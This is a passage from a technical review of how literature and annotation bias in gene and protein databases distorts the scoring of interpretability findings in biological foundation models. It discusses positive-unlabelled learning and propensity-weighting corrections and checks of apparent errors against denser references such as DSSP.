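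In the last step, existing annotations influence which new ones get made, because researchers choose what to study next partly by what databases already contain. *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* (Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri, 2018) describes this cycle. An experiment produces a list of hundreds of genes, and the researchers run an enrichment test on it to find the functions involved. They then follow up the genes annotated with those functions, and their results become new annotations for the same genes. Genes without annotations cannot contribute to the test, so they drop out of the process.

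Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found that understudied genes drop out between a study's results and its title and abstract. Across 148 studies of gene expression, 18,295 genes, most of the protein-coding genes, changed in at least one experiment. The titles and abstracts of these studies named only 161 of them, and those were far better studied than the rest. Later articles that cited the studies named 692, which were about as well studied as the 161. TRRUST mined only abstracts, so it cannot record a relation reported only in a supplementary table.

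### How unequal the entries are

Haynes and colleagues measured the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all genes have the same number of annotations and approaches 1 if a few genes hold nearly all of them. The coefficient for human genes in the Gene Ontology rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017. Values for other databases ranged from 0.33 for Reactome to 0.82 for publications that link genes to diseases, with protein structures at 0.68.

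The rise in the Gene Ontology needs a qualification, since Haynes and colleagues counted only genes with at least one annotation. If $n$ of $N$ genes have annotations and the coefficient among them is $G$, the coefficient for all $N$ is

$$G' = 1 - \frac{n}{N}(1-G)$$

The Gene Ontology annotated 9,664 genes in 2001 and 17,314 in 2017. The coefficient falls from about 0.65 to 0.56 over that period if it is calculated across all 20,698 protein-coding genes on Haynes and colleagues' list. Coverage therefore widened, while annotations became less even among the genes covered. Both figures for 2017 are far from the equal coverage that uniform gaps would require.

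Part of this inequality may be deserved. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of medical or biological importance, such as links to human traits in genome-wide studies, but received 13 times as much attention. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* adds that little-studied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger and active in fewer tissues, which makes them harder to investigate. Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020), however, see no sign in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer* that research effort follows any objective measure of a gene's significance. Haynes and colleagues likewise found no correlation (−0.003) between the number of publications on a gene–disease pair and the evidence from gene expression. But their test included only pairs with at least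 ten publications, and a gene such as BRCA1 can matter in breast cancer without any change in its expression.

The dispute matters for research funding but matters little for scoring. Even if famous genes deserved all the attention they get, their true relations would still be more likely to appear in the reference data than those of less-studied genes.

### Popularity alone predicts entries

Suppose somebody has to predict which genes take part in a given function, but must use the same ranked list of genes for every function. It sounds hopeless, since the list cannot contain information about any function in particular. Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, worked out the best possible list. Let function $i$ have $n_i$ member genes and $m_i$ non-members. Moving a member past one non-member puts one more of the $n_i m_i$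 member–non-member pairs in the right order, which adds $1/(n_i m_i)$ to the AUROC for that function. The best list for the average AUROC therefore sorts genes by

$$M(g) = \sum_{i \,:\, g \in i} \frac{1}{n_i m_i}$$

This is roughly the number of functions that the gene has, with more weight for small functions. Gillis and Pavlidis call it multifunctionality.

The list reached an average AUROC of 0.90 across Gene Ontology groups. As Gillis and Pavlidis point out, this is circular, because they built the list from the annotations it then predicted. Worryingly, real data contain a rough copy of the list. When they ranked genes only by their number of partners in a protein interaction network, the average AUROC was 0.63. GeneMANIA, a prediction program that used the full network, including which proteins interact, reached 0.70. The partner counts alone therefore achieved about two thirds of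 the program's gain over chance.

The list also predicted genes in another kind of reference, sets of disease genes, even though it ranked genes in the same order for every disease. Its average AUROC was 0.76 across 4,069 such sets in OMIM, a catalogue of inherited conditions. On a separate set of candidate genes for Alzheimer's disease, it scored 0.78, while GeneMANIA scored 0.74 using protein interactions.

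GeneMANIA does better on measures that emphasize the top of the ranking. Its average AUPRC was 0.10, against 0.037 for the fixed list, so it did extract information about particular functions. Gillis and Pavlidis respond that a few highly multifunctional genes can also raise AUPRC. They built a network with only 100 connections, linking pairs of genes that shared many functions from a set of 188, and it reached 0.07. This result partly supports their objection, but because they built the network from the annotations, it cannot show how much of GeneMANIA's 0.10 came from highly multifunctional genes.

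Gillis and Pavlidis stress that their results hold whether multifunctionality is real or a product of uneven research. In *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, Pavlidis and Gillis (2012) describe predictions based on multifunctionality as usually correct but generic. A gene with many functions is more likely to have any given one, but the prediction gives no reason to connect the gene with that function rather than another.

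The same shortcut works for regulatory edges. Take a method that knows only the names of Chu and colleagues' 316 best-covered transcription factors. It gives every candidate edge from those factors a score of 1 and every other edge a score of 0. If recorded relations were spread over factors in the same way as the papers, 90% of recorded edges would score 1. Chu and colleagues considered about 2,235 factors, so only about 14% of unrecorded edges would. The AUROC is then

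$$0.5 + \frac{0.90 - 0.14}{2} = 0.88$$

If true relations were spread evenly over all the factors, the method's true AUROC would be 0.50. The earlier result that missing entries barely change AUROC assumed that entries were missing uniformly, and it fails badly here. Even when the candidates are limited to the 1,305 factors that existing resources cover, the method scores an AUROC of 0.83.

In Kendiukhov's attention study, scGPT's edges had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93 against TRRUST. Those runs used their own sets of candidate genes, so the comparison is too loose to show that popularity explains the scores. Still, it shows that an AUROC this high is, on its own, weak evidence that a model has learned which genes regulate which. Researchers can separate the effect of popularity from learned regulation with degree-preserving controls, which keep each gene's number of relations but scramble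 its partners.

### A reversed comparison

Literature bias can also make the better of two methods look worse. Suppose methods A and B each propose 1,000 edges, A among well-studied genes and B among little-studied ones.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 500 | 800 |
| Labelled share among its genes | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Confirmed claims | 250 | 40 |
| True precision | 0.50 | 0.80 |
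| Observed precision | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Method B is right far more often than method A, yet its observed precision is less than a sixth of method A's. Of method B's 960 apparent errors, 760 are true relations that have no entry in the reference data, and only 200 are real errors. Method A has 750 apparent errors, of which 500 are real.

Literature bias also distorts the comparison of recall. Suppose each group of genes has 1,000 true relations. Method A finds 500 of the 2,000, a true recall of 0.25, and method B finds 800, a true recall of 0.40. The reference holds 500 relations from the well-studied group and 50 from the other, so observed recall is 250/550, or 0.45, for method A and 40/550, or 0.07, for method B. F1 combines the distortions in precision and recall. It hardly changes for method A, from 0.33 to 0.32, but drops from 0.53 to 0.05 for method B. A researcher who saw only method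 A's scores would have no sign of the problem.

The order flips when the ratio of the labelled shares exceeds the inverse ratio of the precisions, here 0.80/0.50 = 1.6. Real ratios are probably much larger. In Chu and colleagues' survey, the 316 best-covered factors had on average about 28 times as many papers each as the other 989 factors with any coverage in the existing resources. If entries are proportional to papers and both groups have the same number of true targets per factor, the labelled shares differ by a factor of 28. If the best-covered factors had ten times as many true targets each, the shares would still differ by a factor of 2.8.

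Two methods rarely divide the genes as neatly as A and B do. The problem probably arises more often within a single project, when a researcher picks the layer, attention heads or threshold that agrees best with the reference. A setting that shifts claims towards well-studied genes will raise observed precision even if it lowers true precision, so the researcher will choose it.

A benchmark can hide literature bias by leaving out little-studied genes. *Evaluation of input data modality choices on functional gene embeddings* reports that almost no gene in several curated disease lists had fewer than 15 publications. A high score on such lists is therefore weak evidence that a method works well on little-studied genes, where predictions would be most useful. Dividing each confirmed claim by its propensity would restore the right order, since 250/0.50 is 500 and 40/0.05 is 800, but the propensities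 are hard to estimate.

### Choosing features by their labels

Besides affecting how researchers score a finding, literature bias can determine which parts of a model they examine in the first place. Features with a database label are easier to interpret, so they are a natural place to begin.

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) picked 30 well-annotated SAE features at each of four Geneformer layers, switched off each one in 200 cells, and recorded which features in later layers changed. In a follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), he dropped this selection and switched off each of the 4,065 features at layer 5 that were active often enough to test. He used 20 cells and measured the effects at layers 6, 11 and 17. He counted an edge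 between two features when switching off one changed the other by more than half a standard deviation and the change was sufficiently consistent. This gave 1,393,850 edges. A typical feature had 284, but 72 features had more than 1,000 each.

Eight of the 20 largest hubs, the features with the most edges, had no label from the Gene Ontology, KEGG or Reactome, which is about what chance would produce. Only 53.8% of all the features had a label, so a random draw of 20 would contain about nine unlabelled features on average, and eight or more almost four times in five. The 20 hubs are, if anything, slightly better annotated than the rest, and the two largest both have labels. Kendiukhov presents the eight as a striking sign of annotation bias and concludes that unannotated hubs dominate the layer, but his numbers don't support that conclusion. He describes the data more accurately when he reports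 that labelled features are neither significantly more nor less common among the top 20 or top 100 hubs than elsewhere.

Comparing the two studies at the same layers also suggests that how well a feature is annotated is almost unrelated to how connected it is. In the earlier study, the 30 well-annotated features at layer 5 had on average 191 edges to layer 6 and 62 to layer 17. Across all 4,065 layer 5 features in the exhaustive map, the averages were 171 and 63. The match is only approximate, because the earlier study used ten times as many cells per feature. Kendiukhov describes the exhaustive map as a 27-fold expansion over the earlier study's 52,116 edges, but that comparison is less fair. It attributes those edges to 30 features when they came from 120 features at four layers, and the two studies measured different numbers of later layers.

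Labels and connectivity are nearly unrelated, so a study restricted to labelled features will miss close to half of the important ones, including eight of the top 20 here. That is a good reason not to select features by label, although the data do not show that hubs are especially neglected.

Selection by label can also inflate a later score. In the earlier study, 31,176 edges joined two labelled features, and 52.9% of these edges joined features that shared at least one label. Kendiukhov considers this far above chance, given the thousands of possible labels. But features with many labels, like multifunctional genes, can easily overlap by chance even when there are thousands of possible labels. One of the selected features, labelled "nervous system development", shares 142 labels with one of its targets, so it has at least 142. Two features with 100 labels each, drawn at random from 5,000,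 would share at least one 87% of the time. With eight labels each, they would do so 1.3% of the time. The 52.9% might still reflect real biology, but the relevant comparison is with random pairs of features that have equally many labels.

### When the model and the reference share a source

Agreement between a model and a reference counts as evidence because the two could have disagreed. If both derive from the same data or papers, they will tend to agree whether or not the relation is real. This circularity can occur even in a reference that covers all genes evenly, so it differs from literature bias, which concerns the relations a reference leaves out.

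Shared measurements are one way bias enters the scores, as with STRING's co-expression channel. Müller-Dott and colleagues describe DoRothEA as combining curated relations with others inferred from gene expression. Some of the libraries in ChEA3, another collection of targets, consist entirely of co-expressed pairs. A single-cell model will also associate co-expressed genes. If DoRothEA lists a relation because the genes are co-expressed, a match counts as confirmed regulation even though neither the model nor DoRothEA provides any evidence of it. This circularity raises precision, most of all for relations that are wrong in the same way in both the model and the reference.

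The risk depends on which reference a researcher uses, and which part of it. DoRothEA grades its relations by confidence, and dropping the inferred ones removes the most direct overlap. TRRUST is safer in this respect because its relations come from experiments on individual genes. But it may still depend partly on co-expression, if laboratories chose which gene pairs to test because the genes were co-expressed. A circularity check can measure how much of a model's agreement with TRRUST would arise from co-expression alone.

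Literature bias can also enter the scores when the model and the reference data draw on the same papers, which matters most for text language models. *Benchmarking large language models for identifying transcription factor regulatory interactions* tests such models on pairs from TRRUST, which lists the PubMed articles behind each relation. A model trained on a large text corpus has probably seen many of those abstracts, so a correct answer may show only that it remembers them, not that it can infer regulation. The relations it remembers best are probably those that many papers mention, so circularity and literature bias push the score in the same direction. Relations first published after the model's training data ended would make a cleaner test.

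Even two models may not be independent of each other. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026), scGPT and Geneformer arranged genes similarly, with an average correlation of 0.80 after alignment. Kendiukhov argues that the shared arrangement "almost certainly reflects real biology", because the models had different designs and training data. But he computed each gene's position by running both models on the same tissue datasets and averaging over the cells, so both sets of positions reflect co-expression in those datasets. Kendiukhov names co-expression as the strongest known confound. The similarity is good evidence that the two models pick up a common pattern, but co-expression is enough to explain that pattern, even if neither model has learned anything about regulation.

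## Correcting scores with an estimate of what is recorded

A researcher who knew what fraction of the true findings a reference records could correct much of the error that missing entries cause in a score. The methods for this come from positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of machine learning for data that contain confirmed positives and unlabelled examples but no confirmed negatives. A curated reference fits this description because its entries are the positives, and the unrecorded candidates, some true and some false, are the unlabelled examples.

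*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) formalised the assumption of uniform gaps discussed earlier, which is behind most of this work. Under this assumption, the recorded items are a random sample of the true ones. If that holds, a classifier trained to predict whether a candidate has an entry can also predict whether it is true. The probability that the candidate is true is the probability that it has an entry divided by $c$, the share of true items that are recorded. With $c$ = 0.20, a candidate with a 10% chance of having an entry has a 50% chance of being true.

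### Precision from the class prior

Jain and colleagues use the same assumption to recover a method's precision without any confirmed negatives. Let $r$ be the recall measured on the recorded relations, and $q$ the share of unrecorded candidates that the method claims. Because the recorded relations are a random sample, the method also finds a share $r$ of the unrecorded true ones. These are a share $a$ of the pool, so the method's true claims are a share $ar$ of the pool, and the remaining $q - ar$ are false. Among unrecorded candidates, therefore,

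$$\text{precision} = \frac{a\,r}{q}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{q - a\,r}{1-a}$$

In the earlier example of uniform gaps, $r$ was 0.50, $a$ was 0.02, and the method claimed 525 of 40,000 unrecorded candidates. The formula gives a precision of 0.76 for those claims, or 400 out of 525. Adding the 100 confirmed claims gives 500 out of 625, which is the true precision of 0.80.

That example used the true value of $a$, which nobody knows for a real reference. Suppose a method has a recall of 0.50 and claims 3% of the unrecorded candidates.

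| Assumed $a$ | Precision among unrecorded candidates | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.33 | 2.0% |
| 0.04 | 0.67 | 1.0% |
| 0.06 | 1.00 | 0% |

Changing 0.02 to 0.04 moves a method from usually wrong to usually right, even though the data are the same. The corrected precision is only as accurate as the value of $a$.

It is also easy to use the wrong quantity for $a$. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, relate it to $\pi$, the share of true relations among all candidates, recorded ones included:

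$$a = \frac{(1-c)\,\pi}{1-c\,\pi}$$

When true relations are rare, $a$ is close to $(1-c)\pi$. Using $\pi$ in place of $a$ then inflates precision by a factor of about 1.25 if $c$ is 0.20, and about 5 if $c$ is 0.80. Machine learning researchers have made a similar mistake. Many of their algorithms assume that the unlabelled pool has the same share of positives as the whole population, but the usual tests first remove the labelled positives from the pool. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that this mismatch significantly degraded the performance of such algorithms and made comparisons with other types unfair.

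### Why the data do not fix the class prior

A reference may have few entries because true relations are rare, or because curators have recorded few of them. Both explanations can fit the same data equally well. In the example above, every value of $a$ from 0 to 0.06 fits, while higher values would require more true claims than the method made. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2016) proves the general result that, if all entries are correct, the data are compatible with any class prior from zero up to some maximum.

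Estimators get around this by choosing the maximum. In *Alternate Estimation of a Classifier and the Class-Prior*, Kato, Xu and colleagues (2018) simply assume that the maximum is the true value. The usual justification is a condition called irreducibility, which says that the false candidates are not a mixture containing a share that looks just like the true ones. Roughly, some kind of candidate must occur among the true relations and almost never among the false ones.

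A researcher can find the maximum value of $a$ by training a classifier to separate recorded from unrecorded candidates, then looking for the range of scores where unrecorded candidates are scarcest relative to recorded ones. If a range holds 10% of the recorded candidates but 0.3% of the unrecorded ones, $a$ can be at most 0.03. Reducing each candidate to one score makes the search much easier when the data have many dimensions, and Jain and colleagues prove that this reduction leaves the maximum unchanged if the classifier ranks candidates correctly.

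Choosing the maximum means treating every candidate in that purest range as true. This is a serious problem if the scores come from the method under test, because the correction assumes that the method's best claims are right. With only the one threshold in the table, it would give $a$ = 0.06 and a precision of 1, however poor the method was. The classifier therefore needs information about the candidates other than the method's own scores.

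Even with such information, irreducibility may fail for gene regulation. Strong co-expression can arise without regulation, so expression data probably contain no kind of pair that is almost always a true relation. The estimate of $a$ would then be too high. Literature bias lowers the estimate, because the purest range will tend to consist of well-studied genes, for which the reference has the fewest gaps. There is little reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

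### How well the correction worked

Jain and colleagues tested their correction on the twelve datasets described earlier, once with the true class prior and once with an estimate from their algorithm, AlphaMax. The table shows the average error in AUPRC for four of the datasets when all labelled positives were correct.

| Dataset | True $a$ | Uncorrected | Corrected, true $a$ | Corrected, estimated $a$ |
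|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendigit | 0.243 | 0.710 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Shuttle | 0.139 | 0.578 | 0.009 | 0.192 |
| Pageblock | 0.086 | 0.710 | 0.161 | 0.198 |
| Bank | 0.095 | 0.158 | 0.029 | 0.382 |

The estimated correction reduced the error for both AUPRC and AUROC in eleven of the twelve datasets. The exception was Bank, where the true AUROC was 0.884 and the uncorrected value was 0.842, but direct correction with the estimated prior raised the value to almost 1. Jain and colleagues conclude that corrected measures were "uniformly more accurate", which is right for these data only if the class prior is known. They also advise researchers to report the uncorrected score next to the corrected one, and the Bank result supports that advice.

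The results are less encouraging for regulatory edges. When all entries are correct, the AUROC correction depends on $1-a$, and the median error in the estimates of that quantity was about 0.06. In the earlier calculation for TRRUST, $a$ was about 0.01, so an error of that size would be about six times $a$. The experiments give no sign that the error shrinks when true relations are rarer. Of the three datasets with $a$ below 0.1, two (Pageblock and Bank) had the largest errors of any dataset.

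Some comparisons don't need an estimate. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that if one method has a higher expected AUROC against the unlabelled pool than another, it also has a higher true AUROC. They recommend using this uncorrected AUROC to choose between models, because many researchers had been relying on confirmed negatives, which real applications lack.

Comparisons of accuracy, the share of all candidates that a method classifies correctly, do depend on $\pi$, because accuracy equals, up to a constant, $2\pi r$ plus the share of all candidates that the method leaves unclaimed. A change that raises recall by 0.10 and adds claims on another 0.4% of candidates improves accuracy only if $\pi$ is above 0.02. Both results assume a constant $c$, so neither protects against literature bias.

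### When some entries are wrong

Jain and colleagues extend the correction to references in which only a share $b$ of the entries is correct, which lowers measured recall. If $r_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of entries that the method claims, then

$$r = \frac{(1-a)\,r_{\text{obs}} - (1-b)\,q}{b-a}$$

The same formula gives precision, using this corrected $r$. For the method that claims half the entries and 3% of the unrecorded candidates, with $a$ = 0.02, suppose a quarter of the entries are wrong, as in the regulatory relations that STRING's language model extracts. True recall is then 0.66 instead of 0.50, and precision among unrecorded candidates rises from 0.33 to 0.44.

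This correction assumes that the wrong entries are a random sample of the false candidates, so the method claims them at the same rate as other false candidates (here 1.7%). That assumption is badly wrong if the method and the reference share their mistakes. A method that also claimed half of the wrong entries would have a true recall of 0.50, and the correction would raise its score for errors it had made.

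Estimating $b$ from the data also requires that the true relations are not a mixture containing the false ones. Checking a sample of entries by hand is probably more reliable. AUROC depends only on the difference $b-a$, so errors in $a$ and $b$ can cancel, but precision also depends on $a$ itself.

### Weighting by propensity

All the corrections so far assume that every true relation is equally likely to have an entry. Applying them to a reference with literature bias can make the scores more misleading. In the example of methods A and B, where A works on well-studied genes and B on little-studied ones, the reference records 550 of 2,000 true relations, so $c$ is 0.275 overall. Dividing both observed precisions by 0.275 gives 0.91 for A and 0.15 for B, but the true values are 0.50 and 0.80.

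Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, replace the constant $c$ with a propensity $e$ that depends on known attributes of the item. One of their examples is a knowledge base built from web pages, which have far more text about top sports teams than about minor ones. A recorded item with propensity $e$ stands for $1/e$ true items on average, of which $1/e - 1$ have no entry. For a method with $n$ claims, this gives

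$$\text{corrected precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{confirmed}} \frac{1}{e_i}$$

Each confirmed claim counts as 2 for method A, whose genes have a propensity of 0.50, and as 20 for method B, whose genes have a propensity of 0.05. This restores the true precisions of 0.50 for A and 0.80 for B. The same weights correct recall. The 500 entries for well-studied genes represent 1,000 true relations, as do the 50 entries for the other genes, so recall is 500/2,000 for A and 800/2,000 for B.

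Now suppose the researcher assumes that B's propensity is 0.10. Each confirmed claim counts as 10, B's precision drops to 0.40, and A appears better. The order changes once the assumed propensity exceeds 0.08. Overestimating A's propensity by 0.05 would lower its precision only from 0.50 to 0.45. Bekker and colleagues derive the general rule that each true item counts $e/\hat e$ times on average instead of once, where $\hat e$ is the assumed propensity. Small absolute errors therefore distort the score most for genes with low propensity, which are also the genes that most need the correction.

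Even with the right propensities, B's corrected score is noisy because it is based on 40 claims. If entries are independent, its standard error is about 0.12, compared with 0.02 for A. Weighting also can't correct for missing entries where the propensity is zero. If the reference has no entries for the 749 transcription factors without a candidate paper in Chu and colleagues' survey, true claims about them add nothing to the corrected precision.

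Bekker and colleagues show that scoring fails if it gives each unconfirmed claim partial credit based on how probable the method considers it. A method that declares every candidate true with complete confidence would get a perfect score.

### Where the propensities come from

If any item could have any propensity, nobody could tell a true item with a low propensity from a false one. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that the propensity depends on only some of the attributes that determine whether an item is true. If those attributes are discrete, a researcher can group the items by them and estimate the labelled share for each group. Every group must still meet irreducibility or a similar condition.

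They also developed a method that estimates the propensities and a classifier together, and tested it on eight datasets from which they had removed labels according to known propensities. Its classifiers were significantly better than ones that assumed a constant $c$. Assuming a constant $c$ sometimes worked worse than making no correction and treating every unlabelled item as false.

The evidence that the method recovers the propensities is weaker. Bekker and colleagues call the estimates very accurate because the mean squared error was below 0.1 on all but one dataset. But guessing 0.5 every time would also have kept the error below 0.1, because the true propensities all lay between 0.2 and 0.8. Many of the errors were much closer to zero, which is better evidence of accuracy. The tests did not include propensities as low as B's 0.05, and the researchers specified in advance which attributes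 mattered.

The largest practical trial of propensity weighting comes from systems that choose labels for items from as many as millions of options. Jain, Prabhu and Varma (2016), in *Extreme Multi-label Loss Functions*, proposed weighted versions of precision and proved that the weighting removes the bias if the propensities are correct. They estimated propensities on Wikipedia from its hierarchy of categories. For example, 10 articles had the label "14th century in Italy", while another 45 lacked it but should have had it because they were labelled with one of its subcategories, such as "1300 in Italy". This gave a propensity of 10/(10 + 45), or 0.18. They then fitted a curve that predicts a label's propensity from how often it occurs, and suggested averaged settings of the curve for datasets without a hierarchy.

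The curve became standard, but *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification* (Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2022) identifies serious faults in it. Copying a dataset many times adds no information, yet it moves every propensity on the curve towards 1. The hierarchy also reveals only some of the missing labels, so it gives an upper limit on the propensity. About 300,000 of Wikipedia's 500,000 labels have no subcategories, so they would never count as missing.

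On one set of Amazon products, the weighted precision of the top prediction was 326%. An impossible value like this at least makes the error easy to see. But researchers usually divide the score by the highest score that any prediction could have reached, which turned the 326% into an ordinary-looking 30%.

Schultheis and colleagues also tested whether using the wrong propensities can lead to choosing the wrong model. They removed labels from another Amazon dataset according to one propensity curve and trained two models. On the complete labels, the first model's top prediction was right 86.3% of the time and the second's 78.9%. Weighting by the correct propensities gave nearly the same scores, 86.6% and 79.4%. Weighting by a different curve gave 183% and 389%, which put the worse model far ahead. When they reversed the experiment and removed labels according to the second curve, the wrong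 weights gave the worse model 44.9% and the better one 44.3%. Both scores are below 100%, so a researcher could not have told from them that the weights were wrong.

Rough propensities can still help. Jain, Prabhu and Varma found that training with incorrect propensities could give better results than training with none. In the example, the assumed propensity of 0.10 puts A and B in the wrong order, but the corrected scores of 0.50 and 0.40 are much closer to the truth than the uncorrected 0.25 and 0.04.

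A better source of propensities is a set of randomly chosen items that have all been checked, which Schultheis and colleagues recommend even if the set is small. One of their datasets included 5,400 users who had each rated ten randomly selected items. Comparing these ratings with the ordinary ones gave a propensity for each item, and the values scattered widely around every curve based on popularity. The top prediction of a model trained with these estimates was correct 73.7% of the time, compared with 66.0% with the standard curve and 60.8% with no correction.

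For gene regulation, the set may need to be large. A researcher would need about 200 true relations among little-studied genes to distinguish a propensity of 0.05 from 0.08, the value at which the ranking of A and B reverses. If 1% of candidate pairs are true, finding 200 means testing about 20,000 random pairs, which is realistic only with experiments that measure many genes at once.

### Which interpretability settings qualify

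Interpretability researchers do not seem to have adopted either correction yet. The scores discussed earlier from Simon and Zou, Kendiukhov, and Jedryszek and colleagues are all uncorrected.

Researchers can safely assume a constant $c$ when they delete labels at random themselves, as Oikarinen and colleagues did, or when annotators have labelled a random sample of a model's inputs. The assumption may hold roughly for Swiss-Prot labels within a single protein family. But curators are more likely to miss motifs with unusual sequences, and a model's feature may also be less likely to activate on them. Recall measured on the recorded motifs would then be too high, and so would any precision calculated from it.

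Regulatory databases violate the constant-$c$ assumption. Propensities based on publication counts would be an improvement, and they would allow that famous genes may really have more targets. They would not be enough if laboratories mostly test relations they already suspect, because strong, obvious relations would then be more likely to be recorded than weak ones, even for equally famous genes. If the data do not include the strength of a relation, its effect on recording cannot be modelled. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) describes modelling as impossible when recording depends on unobserved variables.

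A published circuit fits neither assumption well. Its components are not a random sample of the true ones, and those with small effects are probably the most likely to be missing.

When the propensities are uncertain, a researcher can still calculate which values would change the conclusion. Method A's observed precision is 6.25 times method B's, so B is better if the labelled share for A's genes is more than 6.25 times the share for B's. The ratio of these shares, estimated earlier from Chu and colleagues' survey, is 28 or 2.8, depending on whether the best-covered factors have more true targets than the rest. A ratio of 28 favours B and 2.8 favours A, so the comparison remains open until somebody measures how many targets little-studied factors have.

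## Checking the apparent errors

Class-prior and propensity corrections estimate how many unmatched claims are true without examining any of them. Examining some of them is often feasible and replaces an assumption about gaps in the reference data with a measurement. This measurement also has errors, because any checker misses some true relations and confirms some false ones.

### A denser second reference

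Parts of a protein chain wind into helices or stretch out into strands. Swiss-Prot records these shapes for only some proteins. Where a three-dimensional structure exists, a program called DSSP labels every residue as helix, strand or coil (everything else). Comparing the two references therefore shows how many apparent errors are just labels missing from Swiss-Prot.

Jedryszek and colleagues made this comparison for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. Its trunk, a stack of 48 layers, processes the sequence, and a second module then generates the atom positions. The researchers trained probes on the trunk's activations at each residue and tested them on held-out proteins.

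| | Helix | Strand |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against DSSP | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| F1 against Swiss-Prot | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Apparent false positives that DSSP confirms (95% interval) | 90% (82–95%) | 61% (55–66%) |
| Share of all unlabelled residues with this shape in DSSP | 36% | 10% |

The third row covers residues that the probe classified as helix or strand but that have no such label in Swiss-Prot. According to DSSP, 90% of the apparent helix errors were actually helices, compared with 36% expected if unlabelled residues were chosen at random. For strands, the confirmed share was six times what random choice would give, but nearly four in ten were still errors.

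The gap in F1 is harder to interpret than the 90% and 61% figures, which are better evidence. The DSSP labels cover 393 proteins, while the Swiss-Prot labels cover 99, of which only 23 have any helix label and 23 have any strand label. Jedryszek and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept and compared the label sources, each at its own best layer. The Swiss-Prot probes therefore seem to have learned from incomplete labels, so part of their low F1 may come from poor training data rather than unfair scoring.

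These figures also give a rough estimate of the share of helix residues that Swiss-Prot labels. It labels 2,810 in the 99 proteins. If 36% of the other 42,158 residues are also helices, about 15,200 are unlabelled, so the labelled share is roughly 16%. The same calculation gives 32% for strands. If the gaps were uniform, observed precision for helices could not exceed 0.16. But an F1 of 0.41 requires a precision of at least 0.26, even with perfect recall. The helix gaps are therefore not uniform, and the probe may have partly learned to recognise the kind of protein that has labels.

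If the 23 proteins with helix labels are of average length, about 27% of their residues carry the label, not far below the 36% expected. Swiss-Prot therefore probably labels most of the helices in those proteins and none in the other 76. If so, scoring the probe only on proteins with at least one label of the relevant kind would remove most of the apparent false positives without needing DSSP.

The DSSP labels came from structures predicted by another program, AlphaFold. If AlphaFold and Boltz-1 disagreed about a protein, a probe that read Boltz-1 correctly could be scored as wrong. Jedryszek and colleagues therefore ran DSSP on Boltz-1's own predicted structures for all 486 proteins in their evaluation set. The helix F1 rose by only 0.06 to 0.08, and the strand and coil scores fell slightly. The structures do differ, since helices make up 50% of residues in Boltz-1's predictions and 37%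 in AlphaFold's smaller set, but disagreement between the programs explains little of the 0.44 gap between the two references. Both sets of structures are predictions, so this control is stronger evidence about what Boltz-1 represents than about what the real proteins look like.

Few properties have dense labels. DSSP can identify helices from a protein's coordinates, but signal peptides, the short stretches that direct a protein out of the cell or into a membrane, can't be read from coordinates this way. Swiss-Prot labels a signal peptide in 22 of the 99 proteins, and the helix results don't show how many of the other 77 have one.

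### Features narrower than their labels

A second database can also help with individual proteins, as InterPro did for the Nudix box in B2GFH1. In another example from Simon and Zou, feature f/436 activates on a span of about 80 residues in serine proteases, a family of protein-cutting enzymes. Swiss-Prot doesn't label the peptidase S1 domain in one protein that strongly activates the feature, but InterPro lists that domain somewhere in the protein. Feature f/9046 activates next to the sites where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Only one of the proteins Simon and Zou used had these sites labelled, so they proposed positions in the others based on its labels. Those proposals still need validation.

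Simon and Zou picked these cases by hand, so the cases show that some apparent false positives result from missing labels, but not what share do. InterPro is also not fully independent of ESM-2, because it identifies many protein families by sequence patterns, which ESM-2 also learns from.

Missing labels are a particular problem for Simon and Zou's modified F1, which counts recall by domain and precision by residue. A feature that activated at random on 1% of residues would activate at least once in about 95% of domains that are 300 residues long, so it would have excellent recall. Only its low precision would show that it was meaningless, and missing labels distort precision. In practice, the measure did reject meaningless features. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a Swiss-Prot concept with an F1 above 0.5. When Simon and Zou trained the autoencoders on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled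 weights, the only features that did so were for single amino acids.

Recall by domain can also make different features look alike. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) describes four ESM-2 features with the same InterPro label, an ATPase domain found in histidine kinases and HSP90 proteins. The features activate on different parts of the domain, and their activations don't overlap in 80.6% of comparisons on shared proteins. Counting recall by residue makes all four look like poor detectors of the domain, while counting by domain makes them look like copies of one good detector. Neither score shows that each feature tracks a smaller piece of the structure, because the reference has no labels for the pieces.

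### Waiting for later annotations

Another way to check unmatched claims is to wait for new reference data. The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), a series of contests in predicting protein function, does this. In the first round, the organisers released 48,298 proteins without experimentally supported functions and gave participants four months to predict their Gene Ontology terms. They then waited 11 months for new experimental annotations and scored the predictions on the 866 proteins that had gained some. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* describes the second round, which compared 126 methods on 3,681 proteins.

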